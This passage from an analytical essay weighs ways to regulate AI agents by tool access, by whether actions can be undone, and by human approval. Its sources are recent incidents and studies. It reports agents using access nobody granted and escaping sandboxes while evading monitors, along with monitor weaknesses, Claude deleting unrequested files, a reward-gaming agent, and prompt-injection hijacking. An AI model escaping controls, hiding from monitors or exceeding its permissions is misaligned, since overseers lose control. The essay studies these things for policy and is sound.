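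OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that the pause had ended on 1 October, after 11 days. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored web content instead. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as calling this "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. In terms of the ladder, OpenAI split read-only retrieval into live and offline access and kept only offline access.

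Even limiting internet access took considerable work. After July, OpenAI had cut most of the connections between its training environments and the internet but kept some for routine purposes such as logging and authentication. It then used a great deal of computing power to run agents tasked with breaking out. With code and hints from researchers, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of the remaining services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also reports that OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities it found but concedes that future models may find others.

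In both July and September, the agents used access that nobody had granted. On paper, the July test belonged in the sealed-code tier, with set-up B, and the September model was supposed to be offline. A rule that classified systems by their tool lists would have allowed both. To be useful, the rule would have to classify systems by what they can reach. For a model with strong hacking skills, security engineers would have to determine that, and their answer may change with the next model.

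OpenAI's legislative proposal is less specific than its internal rule. In August it asked California to amend SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, to require monitoring for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. In its newsletter, OpenAI describes the requirement as applying to frontier models and doesn't mention tools.

### What a model loses without tools

A cautious developer could withhold all tools from a model, but some kinds of work come close to requiring them. OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini, released with o3 as its first reasoning models able to use every tool in ChatGPT, scored 99.5% on a mathematics competition with access to a Python interpreter. OpenAI warned against comparing this score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the competition easier.

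Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the comparison directly in *The Deterministic Horizon*. Their main test is a puzzle in which a model receives a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and must list swaps between neighbours that turn it into a given target order. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps needed, from 1 to 60. An ordinary search program solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second. They are difficult for a language model because it has to keep track of the exact order after every swap, and a single slip usually ruins the answer.

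One study tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, under five conditions: reasoning without help, knowing the right number of swaps in advance, calling an exact solver, being encouraged to reason for longer, and, for one small model, extra training on worked solutions. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models got 17–42% right without help and 76–94% with the solver. Most of the remaining errors happened when the model passed the puzzle to the solver, for example in a badly formatted request.

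The other conditions helped little. Giving the model the right number of swaps added between 3.6 and 6.9 percentage points, encouraging it to reason longer added about one point, and the extra training added 0.9. A model may therefore be unable to make up for missing tools by reasoning longer, since on these puzzles longer reasoning gave it more chances to make a mistake.

The "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which a model's unaided accuracy falls to 50%. It ranged from 19 to 31 across the main group of models, with GPT-4o at 22 and o3-mini highest at 31. Guo and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which the chance of an error grows with each step:

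ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the basic error rate per step, γ is the rate at which the model's hold on earlier steps weakens, and L is the number of steps over which that hold remains usable. With the paper's values for GPT-4o, the chance of an error is about 2% at the start and 4% at step 20. The probability of completing d steps without an error is then at most about exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²), which falls to one half at 22 steps. For 95% reliability, the limit is between two and three steps. These values were fitted to the same results, so the close match between curve and data isn't independent confirmation.

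Three other tasks were closer to real work: finding bugs across several files, navigating websites, and writing database queries that combine several tables. On the database task, Claude Opus 4.5 got 36% right without tools and 93% with them.

There are good reasons to doubt that models generally lose this much without tools. The solver was exact, so the gap is an upper limit on what delegation can add, and real tools are often worse. A single wrong step ruins the whole answer in the tasks tested, and Guo and colleagues don't predict the same gap for essay writing or short arithmetic problems. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort, which probably understates how far those models can get. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may get further. Only one small model had the extra training, so there is little evidence that training can't close the gap.

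A search program needs no network, account or money, and it can run in a sealed sandbox. The study is therefore a strong argument against a rule that allows only text, at least for exact work such as simulation or checking long calculations, but it doesn't support giving a model an email account. It also doesn't measure what a model loses when it can't look things up. For the biotech company, that loss could matter more than lost arithmetic, because the latest findings about its protein are in papers the model has never seen. A stored library would make up for much of that loss, but OpenAI has not published how much worse its models learn from stored pages than from the live web.

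### Where the four set-ups fall

The choice of tier decides which of the drug company's arrangements a rule would allow.

| Set-up | Highest access | Line above sealed code | Line above read-only retrieval | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, text only | None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| B, sealed sandbox | Sealed code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| C, read-only web and helpers | Live retrieval; helpers have the same | Restricted | Allowed | Needs supervision if the prompt holds company secrets |
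| D, outside systems | Writing, accounts and money | Restricted | Restricted | Needs supervision |

All three versions exempt A and cover D, which a limit on the number of tool calls failed to do. The approach also works better for the two cases from Anthropic's data on business customers. An agent that only watches servers could run all night on read-only access, while one that moves containers of sodium would need permission before it first moved one.

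The rule still covers harmless agents, such as one that adds lunch appointments to a shared calendar, because they write to an outside system just as D does. A rule could exempt low-stakes tools, but then someone has to keep a list of them and decide who may add to it. The July breach shows that the rule can also miss dangerous systems, since a strong enough model in B can turn into something worse than D.

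The main strength of limiting tools is that a deployer can set the tool list, network rules and account permissions before the model starts generating text, and an inspector can check them then. A model provider can do this for products it runs itself, but when it sells access to the model alone, the customer may connect tools later.

The easiest way around a limit on declared tools is to send requests that declare none, ask the model to write commands in its answer, and have a short script run them. The provider would see a text-only conversation. A person can also run the commands by hand, copying them into a terminal without reading them. Rewriting a prompt or a script takes little effort, so a rule that covers only the provider's declared tools would mostly burden the people who declare them honestly.

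Outsiders can check a tool list or network rules much more easily than intentions. They can also test these limits by trying to break out, as OpenAI's agents did, though few regulators could do so at the same scale. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

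## Asking whether an action can be undone

A limit on an AI's tools restricts both adding a lunch appointment to a shared calendar and ordering chemicals. Anyone can delete the appointment a minute later, but nobody can undo the order once the supplier has made, shipped and charged for the compound. A rule could instead apply only to effects that people can't easily reverse.

The argument for a rule about irreversible effects starts from the law's purpose. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) describes both tort law and the EU's AI Act as concerned with the harm that AI imposes on others. A chain of thought, however long, imposes no such harm while it stays inside the computer. The rule would therefore leave reasoning unrestricted, and nobody would have to decide whether reasoning counts as agency or define "goal" and "plan".

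A rule based on whether an action can be undone also puts supervision where it helps most, because people can correct a reversible mistake after they notice it but can only prevent an irreversible one beforehand. It might interrupt little work, since fewer than 1% of agent actions were rated irreversible in Anthropic's February 2026 study of its business customers.

### Why approval does not make an action reversible

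In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a May 2026 paper from a Bavarian research institute, Safin and Balta argue that a payment made by an AI agent is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it. Requiring approval is a decision about the agent's autonomy. Whether an action can be reversed depends on what the tool does and how hard it is in practice to roll back the result.

They grade systems separately for autonomy and for "agency", meaning what a system can perceive and affect, which is close to permission. The agency scale runs from a model with no tools, through sandboxed tools and read-only access, to two levels of write access. At level 4 the system can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments and final submissions.

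A company can make set-up D safer in two ways. A chemist could approve each order, which lowers autonomy but doesn't change the action. Or the company could change the action through "write staging", in which the agent writes only to a pending record and a later step makes the record final. The agent could spend the weekend filling a basket at the supplier and drafting 40 emails, and on Monday a chemist could discard whatever was wrong. Staging needs an outside system that accepts drafts, or an extra layer in front of one that doesn't. It also depends on the final step, because drafts that a script sends every hour are reversible for an hour at most.

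Whether an action can be undone depends partly on who acts, because a bank can reverse a transfer that its customer can't. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore classifies an action by the recovery that the person or company behind the agent can carry out with the rights they already hold. Its scale has five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
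|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Someone can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

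### Acts that agents may never perform

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the common law forbids a person acting on someone else's behalf to delegate that authority without the consent of the person they represent (the principal), except for purely mechanical acts. The rule doesn't govern software, which is not legally an agent. But the reason for it may apply more strongly to AI agents, because they can create helpers faster and in greater numbers than any principal could review.

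German commercial law goes further and names particular acts that a general commercial representative has no authority to perform, such as selling the principal's whole business or its land. Hacker and Holweg want a similar EU list for AI agents, covering sales of core assets, structural changes to a company and commitments above a set value, for example €1 million. Agents could conclude these transactions only with extra safeguards, or not at all. Part of the reason is that an attacker who takes over an agent through prompt injection could otherwise bind its owner to a ruinous contract.

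A list like this effectively makes unauthorized contracts reversible, because a sale the agent had no power to make would not bind the owner. But a court cannot undo the disclosure once a competitor has read an email.

*The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a contribution to a European Commission discussion forum, gives a broader list based on a different concern. Valente worries that people will stop making their own decisions. He judges actions by whether they can be reversed, how large their consequences are, how far they express who the person is, and whether there is time for review. Acts that are fully irreversible and highly personal form a "non-delegable core". His examples include ending an important relationship, making a high-stakes public statement, making an irreversible medical decision and submitting a legal filing. He would forbid agents to perform these even with the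 user's consent, which is hard to defend when the user is in hospital on the day a filing is due. In a reply to a comment he added the creation of further agents, so set-up C would need a person's approval for every helper copy.

Most actions will fall outside any such list, and for these several writers propose varying the agent's authority with the risk. Hacker and Holweg suggest a "traffic light", a standard grade of authority that the agent displays to people as a colour and to other software as data. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave misleading information about bereavement fares. Under the traffic light scheme, the chatbot could have shown that it was authorised to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, and any discount it promised would have been void. A limit would not count if the other side could not have known about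 it.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) puts the same idea as a formula. An agent may take action a on its own if

Pr(a meets the conditions) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action, α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises, and the conditions cover matters such as evidence and procedure. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for a database look-up and 0.999 for a large purchase. An agent that is 97% sure would do the look-up and ask about the purchase. Everything then depends on the probability, which may come from a model's own judgement.

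EU law already points towards grading oversight by type of action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats the boundary between autonomous, human-confirmed and irreversible actions as the central design decision for an agent. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight in proportion to risk, so one fixed setting for a whole system would not be enough, and the deployer must be able to set the boundary for each type of decision.

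### Measuring a side effect

All these proposals assume that someone can recognise an irreversible effect. Some years earlier, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had tried to define one mathematically in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), working with reinforcement learning agents in tiny simulated worlds. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to how far its actions had moved the world from a baseline. They preferred a penalty to a prohibition because banning irreversible effects would also stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

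The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It has an obvious flaw, since it is at its maximum whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability, one of the impact measures that Osogami passed over in favour of counting actions, averages how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

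The current state is s, the baseline is s′, S is the set of all states, and x is any state in S. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It is 1 if the world is already in x, 0 if x can't be reached from s, and, with the discount used in the paper's experiments, 0.99 if x is one step away.

Take a world with one file and two states, "present" and "deleted", and let the baseline be "present". An agent deletes the file.

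- Without a backup, "present" has gone from reachability 1 to 0, and "deleted" has become no harder to reach. The penalty is ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5.
- With a backup that takes one step to restore, "present" has gone from 1 to 0.99. The penalty is ½ × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005, a hundred times smaller.

This agrees with common sense, but scaling it up causes problems. Ignoring the discount, in a world of ten files without backups, deleting one file makes half of the possible combinations of files unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting all ten brings the penalty to 0.999. The first deletion therefore adds more to the penalty than the other nine together, and deleting a temporary file carries the same penalty as deleting a patient's record. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving valuable states more weight, but left this to later work.

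The harder problem is choosing the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. In one simulation, an agent penalized this way took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before it reached a hungry customer, because eating it could not be undone.

Another option is to compare the outcome with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. That solves the sushi problem, but it caused a different problem in some versions of the agent. One received a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. After collecting the reward, it put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have been broken if the agent had never acted.

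Krakovna and colleagues got their best results by comparing how the world would unfold after the agent's latest action with how it would have unfolded if the agent had done nothing at that step. This method has a gap too. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so it would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Computing the measure exactly also requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which they concede is impractical outside such toy worlds.

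Courts will not calculate relative reachability, but the baseline problem also arises in ordinary office work. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a document, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and someone tries to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's paragraph in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the paragraph every time, but where both had changed the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict.

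A backup alone therefore doesn't make a deletion reversible. They set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The party behind the agent can write it back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

### Reading private data

When an agent opens a confidential file, it changes nothing, so on most definitions there is nothing to undo. But if the contents then reach an outsider, nobody can undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi put intended disclosure to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete the message. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a cancellation message as enough to correct a mistaken notification. That may be right if the notification gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it disclosed an unpublished formula.

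Waghmare and Sufi's software handles this with a session guard. Once an agent has read data, any later call that could send information out moves up to R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 29 of the successful attacks, they could tie the attacker's goal to a particular action. The guard would have stopped all 29 for approval, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added only nine approvals to the 1,895 already needed. However, all 11 extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak rather than as ordinary reading.

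### Reversible steps that add up

Suppose the drug company's supplier accepts cancellations within 14 days for a 2% fee. The company can then reverse one order at little cost. But an agent that places and cancels 50 equal orders spends the price of one order on fees, and if it cancels none of them, the company owes for all 50 on the fifteenth day.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores a whole sequence of tool calls. A call with a direct inverse gets the highest score, one that needs compensation loses part of that score, and one that uses something up or has an external side effect gets zero. The system outputs a hard gate and a running total of the loss, which would catch the cancellation fees.

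A rule about reversibility would help less with losses that are missing from the system's map of actions. For example, a competitor could work out which protein the company is studying from forty emails to different researchers, each with one innocent question. Osogami's argument for limiting the length of a sequence applies here, so the rule would probably also need a limit on the number of actions.

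### Text that persuades someone to act

The claim that reasoning changes nothing outside the computer also assumes that the text has no effect on its reader. The best evidence against that assumption is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, posted in June and since revised. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

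In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

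The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over the debaters, who had since received extra coaching.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could each give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat with Claude Opus 4.6, a chat with a professional canvasser, or a chat about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more.

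When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A new donation decision also showed no detectable effect. But the first donations had already gone to the charity, so the persuasion had a lasting result even though its effect on people had mostly faded.

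The experiment differs somewhat from set-up A, which writes one report for a chemist who didn't ask for persuasion. In the experiment, the researchers told the AI to persuade, it replied to each person in turn, and a pound was at stake. Still, participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which matters for anyone who relies on a long report.

A rule would be more workable if it counted only effects that occur without a person deciding in between. If it also counted effects that depend on a reader's decision, it would cover every chatbot and, in principle, every book. The narrower rule would keep set-up A permitted and leave manipulation to other laws.

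### The four set-ups and the four tests

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's classes to the drug question.

| Set-up | Most serious effect | Class | Line at irreversible effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, text only | None until someone reads the report | R0 | Allowed |
| B, sealed sandbox | Changes to its own files | R0 | Allowed |
| C, read-only web and helpers | Searches that may reveal unpublished work | R0, or R4 with a session guard | Allowed, or live requests need approval |
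| D, outside systems | Emails, orders and other organisations' records | Up to R4 | Restricted, unless everything waits as a draft |

The actions in set-up D fall into several classes. The order is R2 while the supplier still accepts cancellations. The database change looks restorable if the agent saved the old record, but the partner's staff may have acted on the new one before the old one is restored. The emails are R4 once they are sent. A rule about irreversible effects can therefore permit most of what the agent does in D and hold back only the last step of each job.

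The line does fairly well on timing, because a developer can class each tool before a run. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a "reversibility ratio" for a whole task, which the task's tool configuration fixes in advance. But a tool's name isn't always enough to tell whether its action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Their software puts any call it doesn't recognise in R4, which is safe but would hold up a lot of harmless work.

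Developers can easily avoid the rule if they decide which of their own tools count as reversible, since they can add an "undo" button to almost anything. *Task-State Governance* warns that such buttons create an illusion of reversibility. A developer could also avoid the rule by having an employee approve the final step without reading what the agent prepared.

An outsider can check whether an action is reversible by trying to reverse it, which makes reversibility easier to check than a system's goals. In one trial, Waghmare and Sufi followed the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a tool that programmers use to track versions of their code. This restored the files but not the record of a half-finished merge.

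Agreement on the classes is harder to get. Sufi, who co-wrote the paper, reviewed a sample of tools from its registry and gave 148 of them a class, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of these classes matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The paper doesn't treat this as a measure of accuracy, and some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change or who would repair it. A company and its regulator would have stronger reasons to make different assumptions.

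A test of reversibility covers the cases better than a count of actions. The agent that monitors servers all night has no effect to undo, while moving a container of sodium is a physical change and belongs in R3. However, reversibility doesn't measure severity. An airline's agent could cancel 5,000 bookings by mistake and refund them all, but the passengers would still have missed their flights. Conversely, of the 203 tools in the registry that change anything, 115 have R4 as their default, and many uses of them are trivial. The value threshold in Hacker and Holweg's list would sort contracts by severity, but emails have no price, so a rule would need another way to distinguish a thank-you note from an email that leaks a formula.

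## Asking whether a person approves along the way

Most rules about irreversible effects eventually require the system to stop and ask someone. A simpler rule would depend only on whether the system asks for approval as it works, regardless of its skill. It would permit a model that could run the drug company's whole project but waits for a chemist's signature at every step, and restrict a much weaker model that runs all weekend unattended.

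### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Like Safin and Balta, the paper separates autonomy from agency. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but works through sums in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

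Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they describe one agent five times, with the same model, tools and computer. Each time the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Everything |
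| 2 | Collaborator | Both, dividing the tasks between them | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks for preferences and direction | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supply passwords, clear obstacles and sign off important actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

A rule that cut this scale between consultant and approver would depend on fine distinctions, because agents at both levels stop for a person. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user needs from it, while a level 4 agent proposes a bulleted summary and waits for approval. A cut between approver and observer is clearer but may achieve little. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses similar risks to one that can earn money without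 any.

A legislator would also need to close a gap in their definition, which treats whoever issues the initial request as the "user", even if that is another AI system. An agent that sent every purchase for approval to the model that gave it the task would count as level 4, even though no person decided anything.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government body, a nonprofit or a company could issue them:

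1. The developer submits a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level.
2. The issuer runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the certificate goes into its metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.
4. If the agent's model, tools or surroundings change, the developer has to renew the certificate.

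The last step could be a heavy burden, since connecting one new database tool may invalidate a certificate. The proposal allows faster renewal for minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor.

The issuer would set an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation", based on the least help the agent needs to reach a required score on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches the score, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, it tries with a person or another AI system approving or rejecting its actions, then with one advising it, and so on, until it reaches the score.

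This procedure makes the level depend partly on capability again. An agent that never consults anyone but often fails would miss the score, so the test would not place it at level 5, even though nobody supervises it. OpenAI's definition of agents has the same problem. An evaluator could avoid this by recording when the agent stops to consult a person, whether or not it finishes the job.

### The UK regulators' scale

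The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published in March, also has five levels and cites Feng and colleagues, but it names the levels after the system:

- A tool does only what someone asks in the moment.
- An assistant plans a few steps and proposes what to do next.
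- An operator handles a bounded job from start to finish once a person authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim.
- A collaborator starts and coordinates work by itself but needs approval for high-impact decisions.
- An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

Two names appear on both scales with nearly opposite meanings. Feng and colleagues use "operator" for a person in full control, while the regulators use it for software that does the whole job. The regulators' levels also rise with memory, initiative and tool use, so sophistication and independence increase together on their scale. A highly capable agent that must ask before every action fits at the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale but has no obvious place on the regulators'.

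DRCF put most working systems at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels largely theoretical. Cursor's browser project, announced two months earlier, probably belonged at a higher level if its agents ran for a week without intervention, as Cursor's chief executive claimed.

The paper recommends clear thresholds at which an agent must ask for approval, such as when it would have to provide payment details, though the paper is explicitly not regulatory policy. Well-chosen thresholds could reduce "consent fatigue", in which users stop reading the requests and agree automatically.

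### Laws that already test for human intervention

Financial regulators have used a similar test for years. The EU's MiFID II directive covers trading in which an algorithm determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention" (quoted in Hogan Lovells, 2016). It exempts software that only routes or confirms orders. The UK kept this test after leaving the EU (FCA Handbook, *algorithmic trading*).

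The word "limited" would be hard to apply by itself, so a more detailed rule explains it. The UK text, given in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. On a plain reading, software that chooses the quantity still falls within the definition even if a trader approves every order.

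The test for high-frequency trading is narrower. According to the FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, the system must, among other conditions, handle orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders", so a system does not qualify if a person decides on each order.

If a chemist signed every order to the supplier in set-up D, the purchase would count as human under the narrower wording but automated under the broader one, because the model would still have chosen the compound, the supplier and the amount. A drafter who borrowed the broader wording would also have to change its reference to "pre-determined parameters", because nobody sets a language model's choices in advance.

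A broad definition works in MiFID II because a firm that falls under it can keep trading, subject to extra duties that Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, describes as new and detailed requirements. The same breadth would cause much bigger problems in a rule that decided whether a developer could release a product at all. Even in finance the terms needed further work, and ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has issued a briefing for national supervisors that clarifies key definitions and draws on a 2024 review of trading controls.

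The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. If the operator has selected the targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous. An equivalent rule for the drug company would specify who must choose the compounds and the email recipients, which is easier to apply than asking whether intervention was "limited".

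California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines catastrophic risk to include a model carrying out a cyberattack without "meaningful human oversight" and causing damage on a very large scale. The phrase separates a model acting by itself from a person using a model as a tool, but the statute doesn't say what makes oversight meaningful. US courts faced a similar question about how much human involvement takes a telephone dialler outside the rules on automatic dialling.

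### How people use checkpoints

The Anthropic study from February 2026 that supplied the earlier risk figures also looked at how people supervise agents. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the records, so Claude did most of the classifying.

In Claude Code, the study measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then became somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and product changes contributed to it. This supports the claim that autonomy can change while capability stays the same.

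Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with every action automatically approved about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic concluded that experienced users had replaced approval with active monitoring. It recommends that lawmakers ask whether people can notice problems and step in, rather than require a person to approve every action, since that would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

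The study's evidence for active monitoring is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, a limitation noted in the study. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions show that people were paying attention, but not that they would have caught a dangerous command. Interrupting also cannot undo an email that has already been sent.

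Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Only 11% of these pauses were for approval or confirmation, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches. A rule that counted every pause as a checkpoint would therefore count many ordinary questions about the work.

Among business customers, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, which suggests that people are less involved when review is hardest. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected it where there was none. But customers may also review results later in software that Anthropic can't see.

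Requiring approval only for the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible would interrupt people about once in every 125 calls.

### What makes an approval meaningful

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same is true of the 93% approval rate in Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

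To find out whether people were reading the permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in an environment built for the study, and knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

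The testers were not protecting their own projects, and people are probably more careful when a mistake would destroy their own work. Still, the drop during a session is a serious problem for any rule that tries to improve safety by adding checkpoints.

In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt, a lawyer, and deVadoss, an AI researcher, argue that meaningful oversight requires the responsible person to have the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm, not just a theoretical right to step in.

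Suppose the drug company's chemist gets a message that reads "Approve order 7731?" She lacks the information to decide unless she can see which compound it is, what it costs and why the model chose it. She lacks authority if her manager expects every order to go through by noon. She lacks time if the supplier's discount expires in two minutes or 40 other requests are waiting.

The format of the request probably matters too. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. A plan shows the purpose of the work before it starts. People may also reject plans more often because plans involve more matters of taste, so the gap doesn't measure safety. But it suggests that a person who reviews one plan exercises more judgement than a person who clicks through 50 commands.

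Reviewing only the plan has a drawback. In the ExxonMobil framework, Zheng and colleagues note that once people set goals and limits and no longer supervise the steps, failures come more often from mistakes in the design. Their middle level of permission is a compromise that lets an agent act without approval if the step is reversible or the company can limit the damage.

### When a second model replaces the approver

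Claude Code's "auto mode" replaced most approval prompts with an automated check, in which a second model blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. On 22 October Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, extending the change beyond programming.

In the experiment, the second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point over the model alone.

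Anthropic's earlier engineering post reports a test of the second model on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, such as by deleting things nobody had asked it to delete. The model let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses staff examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic says switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand, and it doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful review of important systems.

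Data from real use also favour the second model, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users generally chose their mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Anthropic also benefits commercially when people approve less, since it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more code changes.

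The results create a problem for a rule that requires human approval. If a distracted person catches 14% of dangerous commands and a model catches 89%, the rule could make a company use the less safe arrangement. But if the rule accepts a model's approval, it no longer tests whether a person decides, and a system with no person involved would pass.

Requiring both a person's approval and a second model's check helps only if the person looks at something the model doesn't already check. The model can tell whether a command matches the user's request, but it is much less able to judge whether the company should be testing this protein at all. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, as Anthropic notes, but in other fields checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. A chemist's approval is therefore most useful for the few decisions that depend on her knowledge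 or her responsibility for the outcome.

### The four set-ups and the four tests

In the original drug question, the model worked for ten hours with nobody watching. All four set-ups therefore belong at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, including A, which only writes text. The table compares three rules a legislator might base on this section.

| Set-up | Stop every hour for a person | A person approves each outside change | No automated choices in placing orders |
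|---|---|---|---|
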